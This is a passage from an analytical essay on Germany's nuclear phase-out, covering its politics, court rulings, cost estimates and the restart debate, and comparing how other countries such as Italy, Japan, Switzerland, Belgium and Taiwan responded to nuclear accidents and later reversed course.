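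Goebel and colleagues (2015) compared answers to a long-running German household survey from before and after the Fukushima accident. They found that the accident increased people's worries about the environment and the number who described themselves as very averse to risk. The worries later eased, particularly among people who lived near the oldest reactors, which Goebel and colleagues attributed partly to the closures. Voters' fear was therefore genuine, and a government could have responded to it out of conviction or self-interest.

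Another explanation is that the accident returned Germany to a phase-out it had only briefly abandoned. The 2002 law gave reactors a lifetime of 32 years. The seven oldest, which started operating between 1975 and 1980, would have reached that limit between 2007 and 2012. Even with some extra time for outages, most would have closed within a year or two of 2011. The newest three, which started in 1988 and 1989, would have reached it in 2020 or 2021. The 2011 law brought most closures forward only slightly compared with the 2002 law, but by roughly eight to 14 years compared with the law in force on the day of the accident.

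Schneider's network study fits this explanation too. His team surveyed 48 organisations involved in climate and energy policy between August 2011 and October 2012. Of these, 36 supported the shift from nuclear power to renewables, and they held more than three-quarters of the influence, measured by how the organisations rated one another. Opponents were mostly businesses with few links among themselves. Schneider argues that such a large alliance must have taken decades to build. But the survey took place after the law had passed, when supporting it was easy, and few ministries took part.

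The 2011 phase-out was more of a return to earlier policy for the Social Democrats and Greens than for the Christian Democrats, who had opposed the 2002 law. The Christian Democrats' change of position in 2011 was new, and it made the phase-out last. Merkel, a Christian Democrat, led every government from then until 2021, so none had a reason to undo the law.

Without Fukushima, the extension of reactor lifetimes would probably have stood until at least the 2013 election. The Free Democrats lost all their seats in that election, and if they had done so without Fukushima, Merkel would have needed a coalition partner that had promised to cancel the extension. A compromise with somewhat longer lifetimes seems more likely than either the earlier phase-out law or the extension surviving intact. Fukushima certainly triggered the 2011 law and was probably why eight reactors closed at once. It mattered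 less to Germany's decision to eventually stop using nuclear power, which most parties had reached years before.

### What the courts decided

RWE was the only company to challenge the moratorium in court immediately, over its two reactors at Biblis. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the order to close them had been unlawful, because the state ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing or shown the kind of danger that the law required. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December. The government had imposed the moratorium within four days of the accident, before anyone had examined the plants, which left it open to this challenge.

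RWE, E.ON and EnBW each claimed more than €200 million in damages for the three-month moratorium. Regional courts dismissed the claims of EnBW and E.ON in 2016 because neither had contested the shutdown orders when it received them. The companies dropped their remaining claims over the moratorium as part of a settlement on nuclear waste, under which they paid about €24 billion into a public fund for storing the waste.

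E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall argued that the 2011 law had taken their property without compensation. The Constitutional Court rejected most of this argument on 6 December 2016. It held that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had restricted the use of the plants without taking them for itself. The court also held that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to speed up the exit, even without new evidence of danger in Germany. Parliament did not have to compensate the companies for the extra years granted in 2010, which they had not earned through their own investment.

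The court found fault with the 2011 law on two narrower points. The 2002 law had promised each owner the right to generate a set quantity of electricity, and the closing dates fixed in 2011 left RWE and Vattenfall with more than their remaining reactors could produce in time. Companies had also invested in their plants between late October 2010, when the Bundestag approved the extension, and mid-March 2011, and they had been entitled to rely on a law that parliament had just passed.

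Part of RWE's unused allowance came from Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor on the Rhine that had run only briefly before a court cancelled its licence in 1988, partly because regulators had neglected the risk of earthquakes. Winter explains that the state government later persuaded the owner to give up its claim for damages in return for an allowance usable at other plants. More than 20 years after the reactor stopped, the allowance became a claim against the federal government.

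Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but Vattenfall challenged it, and in 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law was inadequate and had never taken effect. In March 2021 the government settled with the four companies for €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, also dropped an international arbitration case in which it had claimed more than €4 billion. Its large share came from Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, the two reactors that had been idle before the accident.

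The state also lost the fuel tax from the 2010 deal. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the federal government had no power to levy such a tax, and the companies got back about €6.3 billion plus interest. The refund took away what the government had gained from the deal it abandoned after Fukushima, but it was not compensation for the phase-out.

### The last winter

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting more than half of its natural gas from Russia, and its last three working reactors were due to close on 31 December. The Greens and Social Democrats were back in government, this time with the Free Democrats. Russia cut gas deliveries over the summer and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Many French reactors were also out of service for repairs, so Germany was exporting electricity to France.

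The Green economy minister, Robert Habeck, wanted to hold two of the three reactors in reserve. The Free Democrats wanted to buy new fuel and run all three until 2024. On 17 October Chancellor Olaf Scholz used his formal power to overrule ministers and let all three run until 15 April 2023 on the fuel they had. Parliament changed the law in November, and the reactors closed on that date in April.

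The government delayed the phase-out by only three and a half months during the worst European energy shortage in decades. Schneider attributes this to the identity of the Greens, whose founding cause was opposition to nuclear power. Practical obstacles mattered as well. The companies had planned for years to close the reactors in December 2022, had ordered no fuel beyond that date and were reluctant to start again. A poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023 found that 59 per cent of Germans thought closing the reactors was wrong and 34 per cent thought it was right.

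### Estimates of the cost

Researchers estimating the cost of the phase-out have to decide what would have replaced the lost electricity, and they disagree mostly about this. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on German power plants from 2010 to 2017 to train a machine-learning model that predicts each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, the weather and other conditions. They ran the model with the actual reactor closures and again without them. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. Because the model showed which coal plants ran more, the researchers could estimate the extra pollution around each one.

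A working paper put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner, reporting on the paper, gave figures of 1,100 extra deaths and $8.7 billion in pollution costs a year, or about $8 million per death. European governments usually place a much lower value on preventing a death, so a large part of the cost estimate depends on the value chosen, although the number of deaths does not.

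The final version of Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) reduced the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) explains that coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear power after the model allowed for faster investment in renewables, and that wholesale electricity prices rose. The study also concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

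By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents that released large amounts of radioactive material, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 would have had such an accident about once in 700 years. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or about €180 billion. By this rough calculation, closing the German reactors would save an average of about €250 million a year in accident costs, less than a tenth of even the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost.

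For the phase-out's costs and benefits to balance, an accident in Germany would have to cost more than €2 trillion, about 12 times as much as Fukushima. This is possible, because Germany is densely populated and wind carried most of the Fukushima release out to sea. Some German worst-case estimates run into trillions of euros, but they assume a release much larger than Fukushima's, and such a release would be rarer.

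Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate much higher totals for 2011 to March 2026, with 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide, about 24,000 early deaths and a cost of €74 billion. They used a simpler method, subtracting each later year's nuclear output from the 133 billion kilowatt-hours that German reactors produced in 2010 and assuming that coal had replaced 98 per cent of the difference up to 2023.

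This comparison assumes that all 17 reactors would have kept up their 2010 output until 2026, which no German law had ever allowed. Even under the 2010 extension, the oldest plants would have closed by about 2020. The €74 billion figure also assumes a price of €78 for every tonne, the price of a European emissions permit in September 2025, although permits cost less than €10 for much of the 2010s. The assumption about coal is more defensible, because Jarvis and colleagues also found that coal replaced most of the lost nuclear power. But their hourly model allowed for imports, which the simpler method leaves out.

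Emblemsvåg (2024), in *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?*, put the cost of the whole energy transition since 2002 at €696 billion. He argued that keeping the existing reactors would have saved about €600 billion, and that keeping them and also building new ones would have saved €332 billion. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues, in *Critical response to the scientific article*, pointed out that he had added €309 billion of subsidies to the €387 billion that owners spent on renewable plants, even though the subsidies helped pay for those same plants. They compare this to a student who pays €300 a month for a car, €200 of which comes from his parents. Emblemsvåg's method would price the car at €500 a month.

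If the subsidies are removed from the calculation, the saving from building new reactors almost disappears, and the saving from keeping the old ones falls to about €290 billion. The critics, who work at Fraunhofer research institutes, also doubted some of his other data, including the cost of early wind farms. The corrected figure is therefore also unreliable, but it fits the general finding that keeping a finished reactor is much cheaper than building a new one.

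The closure of the last three reactors had much smaller effects. They produced 29.5 billion kilowatt-hours in their final year, about 6 per cent of the public supply, according to Fraunhofer ISE, a solar energy research institute. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A – Germany's nuclear exit* reports that renewable output rose by more than that in the next 12 months, while fossil fuel output fell from 210 billion to about 160 billion kilowatt-hours. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Prognos that keeping the reactors would have cut wholesale prices in 2024 by 0.3 cents a kilowatt-hour, about 1 per cent of a household bill. Veronika Grimm, an economist who advises the government, expected a significant effect on wholesale prices but gave no figure.

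Supporters of the exit often cite these figures to show that coal did not replace the last reactors. But Germany also went from exporting 21 billion kilowatt-hours to importing 22 billion, a change of 43 billion that accounts for most of the fall in fossil generation. With the reactors running, Germany could have burned less coal and gas, or imported less. Agora Energiewende, a think tank that supports the energy transition, argues that closing the reactors made room for wind and solar power and helped win political support for them. If so, comparisons that assume renewables would have grown as much without the phase-out overstate the harm it did. Nobody has convincingly measured how much the phase-out helped renewables, which were already growing quickly before 2011.

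### The argument over a restart

In 2015, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out, according to a survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite. In April 2024, a year after the last closure, the price-comparison company Verivox found that 51 per cent called the phase-out a mistake and 28 per cent fully supported it. By then, gas shortages and high prices had made the loss of nuclear electricity easier to notice, and 13 years had passed since Fukushima.

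The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, who had passed the 2011 law, later criticized it. In April 2024 the Christian Democrats asked the Bundestag to stop the dismantling of the last three plants until a new government could decide. Their secretary general called the exit a "historic mistake". Habeck replied that his government had only carried out their own decision.

The Christian Democrats won the 2025 election after promising to examine a reactor restart, but they needed the Social Democrats to form a government, and the coalition agreement did not include a restart. In March 2026 the far-right Alternative for Germany proposed bringing reactors back, which an older generation of protesters still opposes (CNA, 2026). That June a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers wrote to the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", according to *Former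 managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

Euronews (2026) reported that in November energy experts were still calling for a return to nuclear power. On 4 December, Heatmap's *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany as the main open question in a continent otherwise moving back toward nuclear power.

The former owners have shown little interest in restarting the plants. They have reassigned their staff and no longer have operating licences or a supply of fuel. PreussenElektra, the E.ON subsidiary that ran Brokdorf, plans to build a large battery storage facility on the site. Dismantling continues at the last three plants, and even Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, who regard the phase-out as a disaster, accept that this makes a restart increasingly unlikely. Soon, a government that wanted nuclear power again would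 have to build new reactors, which the 2002 ban still forbids.

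## How other countries responded to Chernobyl and Fukushima

About 30 countries were running commercial reactors when the Fukushima plant failed, and most of them did not follow Germany in phasing out nuclear power. They inspected their reactors, ordered improvements and kept operating them, as most governments had after Chernobyl. News of each accident reached all of them within days, so most of the variation in their responses must come from differences between the countries. Fallout explains part of the variation after Chernobyl, which contaminated Europe far more than anywhere else, but very little after Fukushima.

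The table lists the main decisions. Austria's came before any of the famous accidents, and Belgium's came eight years before Fukushima.

| Country | Decision | Year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Voters rejected a finished plant | 1978 | No nuclear power |
| United States | New safety rules, no exit | 1979 | Largest reactor fleet in the world |
| Sweden | Phase-out by 2010 | 1980 | Six reactors running, phase-out abandoned |
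| Philippines | Finished Bataan plant not to run | 1986 | Plant has never run |
| Soviet Union | Repairs, no exit | 1986 | Russia and Ukraine still rely on reactors |
| France | No change | 1986 | Most of its electricity is nuclear |
| Italy | All reactors closed, later plan to return rejected | 1987–90, 2011 | New law lets the government write rules for reactors |
| Belgium | Phase-out law | 2003 | Law repealed, two of seven reactors running |
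| Japan | No formal exit, but all reactors idle by 2012 | 2011–12 | 15 reactors restarted since the accident |
| China | Approvals suspended, then resumed | 2011–12 | Still building |
| Switzerland | Ban on new reactors | 2011, confirmed 2017 | Vote on lifting the ban in February 2027 |
| Taiwan | Phase-out by 2025 | 2016 | All reactors closed, voters in favour of a return |

### American orders and Three Mile Island

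American reactor orders collapsed years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although people often date the end of American reactor building to the accident. Figures from the US Energy Information Administration show about 40 orders in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only 13 in total over the next four years. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The Option Space, an online newsletter that has compared how governments reacted to several disasters, lists the reactors cancelled between 1980 and 1984 and the lack of any new approval until 2012 among the accident's consequences.

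Reactor cancellations sped up only slightly after 1978. Utilities dropped about 46 reactors from 1974 to 1978, roughly nine a year, and about 60 from 1979 to 1984, roughly ten a year. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year until the 1973 oil crisis and by less than half that afterwards, so companies no longer needed the plants they had planned. High interest rates also made a reactor that took ten years to build very expensive.

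The accident made plants slower and more expensive to finish, as the Long Island Lighting Company found at Shoreham, and it probably made a revival less likely. Even so, the number of working American reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many that were already under construction.

Three Mile Island had a clearer political effect in Sweden, where nuclear power had already helped bring down a government in 1978. The Social Democrats had resisted a referendum, but their leader, Olof Palme, accepted one a week after the accident. All three options on the ballot in March 1980 involved an eventual phase-out, and parliament then set 2010 as the end date. It also let the industry finish the reactors under construction, doubling the number in use from six to twelve.

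In 1980, Swedish politicians set a 2010 deadline for closing the country's nuclear reactors, late enough that none of them would have to enforce it. After Chernobyl, the government planned to close the first two reactors in the mid-1990s, but the parties dropped that plan in 1991. Only two reactors had closed by 2010. In June of that year, parliament voted by a margin of two to let companies replace the old reactors with new ones.

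Austria's experience suggests that a country can give up a plant without an accident. In November 1978 its voters decided by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent not to start the finished reactor at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people who had no strong view about reactors voted against him. The plant's supporters tried for years to reopen the question, until Chernobyl ended their efforts.

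### Italy and the Philippines

Italy is the only country that closed a working nuclear fleet soon after Chernobyl. It had built four commercial reactors, of which one had already closed and the other three supplied less than 5 per cent of the country's electricity. A 1970s plan had called for about 20 reactors, but local opposition had held up nearly all of them.

After Chernobyl, opponents of nuclear power in Italy collected signatures for a referendum, and Italians voted in November 1987. Italian referendums can only repeal existing law, so opponents could not ask voters directly whether to close the plants. Instead, three questions concerned the state's power to choose a reactor site when local councils would not, payments to towns that accepted power stations, and the state electricity company's part in reactors abroad. About 80 per cent of voters chose repeal, according to Vinciguerra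 (2026), in *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum*, though the majority was somewhat smaller on the question about foreign reactors.

The Italian government could have complied with the referendum result and kept the existing plants. But most of the large parties had recommended a yes vote, and ministers treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general. They closed the Latina reactor within weeks, stopped building a large plant at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, and formally closed the last two reactors in 1990.

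Chernobyl played a large part in Italy's decision to close its nuclear plants. Earlier opposition had slowed the building of new plants without closing existing ones, and the parties acted only after the accident. It was also easier for Italy to act on the vote because it had so little nuclear power to give up. Italy has since imported much of its electricity, and Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, writes that it became one of Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbours' reactors.

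The Philippines also had a finished nuclear plant, which, unlike Shoreham, belonged to the state. President Ferdinand Marcos ordered the 621-megawatt reactor at Bataan, west of Manila, from the American company Westinghouse in the 1970s. After Three Mile Island, he stopped work and set up an inquiry, which found the design unsafe. He then let construction resume with changes that raised the price. By 1985 the plant was essentially complete and had cost more than $2 billion, nearly all of it borrowed. A businessman close to Marcos had collected commissions on the contract. In June 1985 opponents of the plant led a three-day general strike in Bataan.

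Ferdinand Marcos fled the Philippines on 25 February 1986, two months before Chernobyl. Many people who had campaigned against the Bataan nuclear plant, among them the former senator Lorenzo Tañada, supported the new president, Corazon Aquino. Soon after the accident, her government announced that it would not run the reactor.

Either Chernobyl or the change of government might have been enough to stop the Bataan plant, but the change of government seems the stronger cause. The plant was a symbol of Marcos's rule, it had no operating licence, and the new ministers had no reason to defend it. The arguments for running it were the electricity and the debt, which they had to pay either way. By the early 1990s Manila was losing power for many hours a day, and the country did not finish paying for Bataan until 2007. Without Chernobyl, Aquino might have ordered more safety reviews and left a later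 president to decide.

Poland was similar. In 1990 its first government after communism cancelled a half-built Soviet-designed plant at Żarnowiec, on the Baltic coast, after voters in the region had rejected it. The new governments in the Philippines and Poland could blame the cost of the plants on the regimes they had replaced. Merkel's government could not do the same in 2011 because it had extended the lives of Germany's reactors itself.

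### The Soviet Union and France carry on

The Soviet Union kept operating the Chernobyl plant after the accident. The plant's first two reactors restarted before the end of 1986 and the third in December 1987. Engineers made other reactors of the same type safer by changing the fuel, adding material that absorbs neutrons and speeding up the emergency shutdown. But officials cancelled or stopped several projects in the late 1980s, when looser censorship let local people protest, and in 1990 Ukraine's parliament suspended new construction. It lifted the suspension in 1993, when the economy had collapsed and fuel was short. Chernobyl's last reactor closed only in December 2000, after Western governments had promised money.

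Armenia, then a Soviet republic, closed its only nuclear plant after the earthquake of December 1988. It restarted one of the plant's two reactors in 1995, after several winters with only a few hours of electricity a day. Belarus, which received more of Chernobyl's fallout than any other country, opened its first nuclear plant in 2020.

In 1986 France already got about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and no large party wanted to stop using them. It began only two new reactors between 1986 and the end of the century, but this was because the state electricity company had overestimated demand in the 1970s and had more capacity than it needed, not because of Chernobyl. As in the United States, looking only at the number of new reactors would overstate the accident's effect.

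### Two treaties in five months

Governments that would not give up their reactors still agreed on how to warn one another of accidents. On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, adopted two binding conventions. The first requires countries to notify others quickly of an accident that could spread radioactive material across a border. The second sets out how countries request and offer help.

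The Option Space attributes the speed of the treaty-making to conditions already in place. The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA, which both sides in the Cold War trusted, and the agency had technical and legal staff who could draft a treaty. The harm had crossed borders, and the Soviet government was embarrassed that Swedish instruments had revealed the accident. One can add that the agency had published voluntary guidelines on accident notification and emergency assistance in 1984 and 1985, which gave the drafters most of their text. This fits Kingdon's account of policy change, in which proposals are often developed before the event that gets them adopted.

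Neither convention limits how a country builds or runs its reactors. A 1994 safety treaty calls for governments to report to one another but has no penalties. Governments negotiated no treaty after Three Mile Island, which harmed nobody abroad. American companies responded to that accident by setting up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl.

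Fukushima produced only a non-binding plan of action, perhaps partly because governments had already closed the obvious gap in 1986 by agreeing to warn each other of accidents. But when Switzerland proposed stronger rules for existing reactors, the United States and others objected, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration. They had been willing to accept a duty to warn, which required little of them until an accident happened.

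### Japan's long shutdown

Before the earthquake of March 2011, Japan's 54 reactors supplied nearly 30 per cent of its electricity. Japan passed no phase-out law, but by May 2012 none of them was running. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and as each one stopped, the prefectural governor or town mayor was reluctant to let it start again. These officials have no legal veto, but power companies have agreements with them and by custom wait for their consent. Apart from two at Ohi, which ran for just over a year, no reactor restarted until August 2015.

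In September 2012 the Democratic Party of Japan's government proposed to end nuclear power by the 2030s. Business groups protested and the cabinet declined to adopt the plan in full. The Liberal Democrats, who had promoted nuclear power for decades, won the election that December and dropped the target. Japan therefore had a long, unplanned moratorium on nuclear power but never terminated it.

Japan's new regulator issued much stricter rules in 2013, and companies decided that many older reactors were not worth upgrading. Including the wrecked and damaged reactors at Fukushima, 21 of Japan's 54 reactors are now permanently closed. To restart the other 33, companies needed the regulator's approval and the support of local politicians, and sometimes had to defeat a lawsuit. In 2016 a court shut down two reactors the regulator had already approved.

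Japan's nuclear shutdown caused deaths as well as costing money. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts as imported fuel replaced nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold a little over a quarter of the population. Like the figures for air pollution in Germany, this estimate depends on a statistical model.

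Japan's reactors have restarted slowly. In early 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted its first reactor since the accident, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. That made 15 restarts in Japan, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a survey on Nippon.com. Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) puts nuclear output at 101 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, a little over a third of its 2010 level, and projects only 123 billion by 2035.

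Japan's leaders now openly support nuclear power, but other problems are delaying their plans. In September Ziegler (2026, *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*) reported that a data scandal and late start-ups were holding them back. In November TEPCO postponed its second restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). The country still has nowhere to put its most radioactive waste.

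### Exits and bans after Fukushima

Italy had no reactors to close in 2011, but Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build some and had passed a law to allow it in 2009. Opponents had already secured a referendum on the law for June 2011. After Fukushima, the government suspended its plans for a year and then tried to repeal the law before anyone could vote on it. Berlusconi said publicly that he hoped to return to the subject once Italians had calmed down. The vote went ahead, and 94 per cent backed repeal on a turnout of about 55 per cent. It was the first Italian referendum on repealing a law since 1995 to pass the 50 per cent turnout that the constitution requires for a valid result. The ballot also included two questions on water services and one on a law that helped Berlusconi avoid his own trials, so fear of reactors was not the only reason people voted.

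Switzerland had been arguing about nuclear power since 1975, when protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, near Basel. In 1990, four years after Chernobyl, voters approved a ten-year halt to new plants but rejected a phase-out. By early 2011 companies had applied to build three new reactors. That February, four weeks before the Fukushima accident, voters in the canton of Bern narrowly favoured replacing the old plant there. The federal government suspended the applications three days after the earthquake, and in May it decided not to replace any of the country's reactors. Voters confirmed the policy in 2017 by 58 to 42 per cent. The earlier Bern vote is good evidence that Fukushima changed Swiss policy.

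The Swiss law bans new reactors but sets no closing dates for existing ones, which can run for as long as the regulator considers them safe. One has closed, in 2019, because its owner decided the upgrades were not worth the money. The law was much easier to pass than Germany's, and it gave the owners little to sue over.

Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) traces Taiwan's decision to end nuclear power to the founding of the Democratic Progressive Party in 1986, 25 years before Fukushima. The party opposed nuclear power as part of its struggle against the authoritarian Kuomintang government, which had built all six of the island's reactors. During its first period in office, from 2000 to 2008, the party halted construction of a fourth plant, although work soon resumed, and wrote the goal of a "nuclear-free homeland" into law.

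Fukushima strengthened Taiwan's anti-nuclear campaign while the Democratic Progressive Party was out of power. In 2014, after large protests, a Kuomintang government mothballed the nearly finished fourth plant. The Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency in 2016 and said it would close each working reactor when its 40-year licence ran out. The last one stopped in May 2025. Because a state company owned the plants and the licences expired, the government had no private owner to compensate.

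Belgium passed its nuclear phase-out law in January 2003, under a coalition that included the Greens, though many lists count it among the countries that left nuclear power because of Fukushima. In 2009 a later government agreed with the plants' owner to keep the three oldest reactors open for another ten years, but the law was never changed. After the accident, a new coalition returned to the 2003 timetable, then softened it twice to avoid electricity shortages. As in Germany, Fukushima mainly interrupted a move away from an earlier decision to phase out nuclear power.

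Elsewhere the accident caused delay. China suspended approvals for new plants five days after the earthquake and ordered inspections. It began approving reactors again in late 2012 but has still not built any inland. It had 13 working reactors in 2011 and has several times that number now. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) links to news that builders started a third reactor at Taishan, on China's south coast, in November 2026. In the United States, regulators licensed two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012, less than a year after the accident. The commission's chairman cast the only vote against, because the licence did not require the company to make the changes found necessary after Fukushima. India started a new plant in 2013 despite protests from nearby fishing villages, and the United Arab Emirates began building its first four reactors.

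### What separated the countries

Several researchers have tried to explain these differences statistically or by close comparison. In a 2014 study, the economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei examined how much reactor capacity 31 countries had under construction from 1965 to 2009, allowing for their energy use. She found that Three Mile Island had no negative effect on construction worldwide. Chernobyl did, but the effect wore off in some groups of countries after ten to 30 years. The data stop before Fukushima, and they cover only construction, so they don't distinguish a country that keeps its old reactors and orders no more from one that plans to give up nuclear power.

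In 1995 the sociologists Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak compared Western European countries' reactions to Chernobyl. They found that the strength of protest depended far more on whether an anti-nuclear movement already had allies and some past success than on how much fallout a country received. In France, for example, a once-large movement had lost nearly every fight by the early 1980s and could make little use of the accident.

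Bettina Wittneben reached a similar view of Fukushima in her 2012 comparison of Germany and Britain. She pointed to Germany's state elections, its long history of protest, its greater confidence in renewable energy, its more alarming news coverage and a sense that Japan was much like Germany. Because she compared only two countries, it is impossible to tell which of these five factors mattered most.

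Phil Johnstone and Andy Stirling, of the University of Sussex, also compared Germany and Britain, and their findings made the difference between the two harder to explain. They drew up 30 indicators from research on how technologies decline, such as the strength of the nuclear industry, the cost of alternatives and public support, and assessed whether each made an exit more likely in Germany or in Britain. Most of the indicators concerning the industry itself suggested that Britain was more likely to exit, since it had a weaker reactor industry and better wind. The two that fitted Germany's decision to leave nuclear power and Britain's to keep it were the quality of democratic institutions and Britain's need for nuclear skills to run its submarines and weapons.

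The weapons explanation is plausible for Britain, where ministers and naval contractors have linked the two workforces. It also fits the fact that all seven nuclear-armed countries with commercial reactors in 2011 kept them. But Canada, Finland, South Korea and the Czech Republic have no nuclear weapons and kept theirs too. Most armed states are also large countries with many reactors and powerful state companies, which would make giving up nuclear power difficult anyway.

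A country's dependence on nuclear power is a weak guide to whether it chose to abandon it. In 2010 reactors supplied 51 per cent of Belgium's electricity and 38 per cent of Switzerland's, and both countries chose to phase them out. Britain, at 16 per cent, and China, at under 2 per cent, did not. Dependence seems to affect the speed of exit. Italy and the Philippines stopped at once because they had little or nothing to switch off. Governments that relied on their reactors chose dates ten, 20 or 30 years away, and later politicians moved those dates.

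Elections mattered where a party could gain from the issue. Finland held an election five weeks after Fukushima, and the Greens joined the new government, but it kept the permits parliament had granted for two reactors in 2010. In France, the Socialists needed the Greens as allies and agreed to close one experimental reactor in 1997 and, in a deal before the 2012 election, the oldest commercial plant, Fessenheim, but they left the rest of the fleet alone. Small green parties seem able to win a closure or a promise in coalition talks, but a national exit has usually also needed the support of a large party.

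The best single predictor of whether a country abandoned nuclear power is whether a serious campaign to do so, backed by a political party, existed before the accident. Italy, Switzerland, Taiwan, Belgium and Germany all had one. Such a campaign is not sufficient, because France, Spain and the United States also had large movements. The predictor is also easier to apply in hindsight, since historians look harder for early opposition in countries that ended up abandoning nuclear power.

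### The reversals

Most of these decisions are now being reversed, at least on paper, and Belgium has gone furthest. Its last two reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, were due to close at the end of 2025, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 the government opened talks on running them for ten more years. The energy minister who did so was a Green, like Robert Habeck in Germany, but she had much more time. The Belgian government changed its mind more than three years before the closing date, so the owner could order fuel and carry out the safety work, whereas Habeck had a few months.

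The owner, the French company Engie, did not want to keep running the reactors, so it could set terms for continuing. It agreed to run two of them in a joint venture with the state, which took over responsibility for the nuclear waste in return for a fixed payment of €15 billion from Engie. In May 2025 parliament repealed the 2003 law, including its ban on new plants, by a large majority. Five of the seven reactors have still closed, the last in late 2025.

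In April 2026 the Belgian government began negotiating to buy all seven reactors, with their staff and liabilities. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagree on the price and have set a deadline of 12 December. The prime minister, Bart De Wever, has draft laws ready to force a takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The state previously only licensed the reactors, but it may have to own them to keep them because the company has lost interest.

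Switzerland's parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new nuclear plants, as an alternative to the popular initiative "Stop the Blackout". The energy minister, Albert Rösti, argued that the country needed the option for its long-term security of supply, while the left wanted the money to go to renewables (Federalna, *Švicarski parlament podržao ukidanje zabrane izgradnje novih nuklearnih elektrana*, 2026). By October opponents had handed in more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, which required 50,000 (Le News, 2026). Swiss citizens will vote on 28 February 2027.

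Italy's parliament has voted to return to nuclear power, by 155 to 86 in the lower house in June 2026 and by 81 to 51 in the Senate on 23 September. According to *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), by the Italian fact-checking site Pagella Politica, the law does not authorise a plant or name a site. It gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. The minister in charge has mentioned 2033 or 2034 for the first plants, which would probably be small modular reactors, a type still in development. Those dates look optimistic, because Italy has failed for years to find a town willing to take the waste from its old reactors.

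In 2018 Taiwan's voters struck the 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power out of the electricity law, but the government carried on with the closures. In 2021 they rejected finishing the fourth nuclear plant. In August 2025, three months after the last reactor closed, 74 per cent of those voting wanted the Maanshan plant to restart, but the 4.3 million votes in favour fell short of the quarter of the electorate that the law requires. On 28 November 2026 a proposal to abolish the nuclear-free policy passed easily, with 62 per cent of the vote and 7.4 million votes in favour.

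The share of Taiwanese voters in favour was lower in 2026 than in 2025, but the proposal passed because the vote took place on the same day as local elections. *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (Wu, 2026) quotes the political scientist Wei-hao Huang, who hardly saw the subject come up in the campaign and thought the Kuomintang had used it to bring out its own supporters. The two results depended on turnout as much as opinion. More than four million people voted against the proposal in 2026, so many people still oppose nuclear power.

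The referendum does not restart any reactors. The cabinet says that nuclear power must first meet conditions on safety, waste and social consensus, and the last condition gives it considerable discretion. President Lai Ching-te has nevertheless moved away from his party's old position. The state power company submitted a restart plan for the Maanshan plant in March, and the regulator finished reviewing it in September. The plant could run again in about two years.

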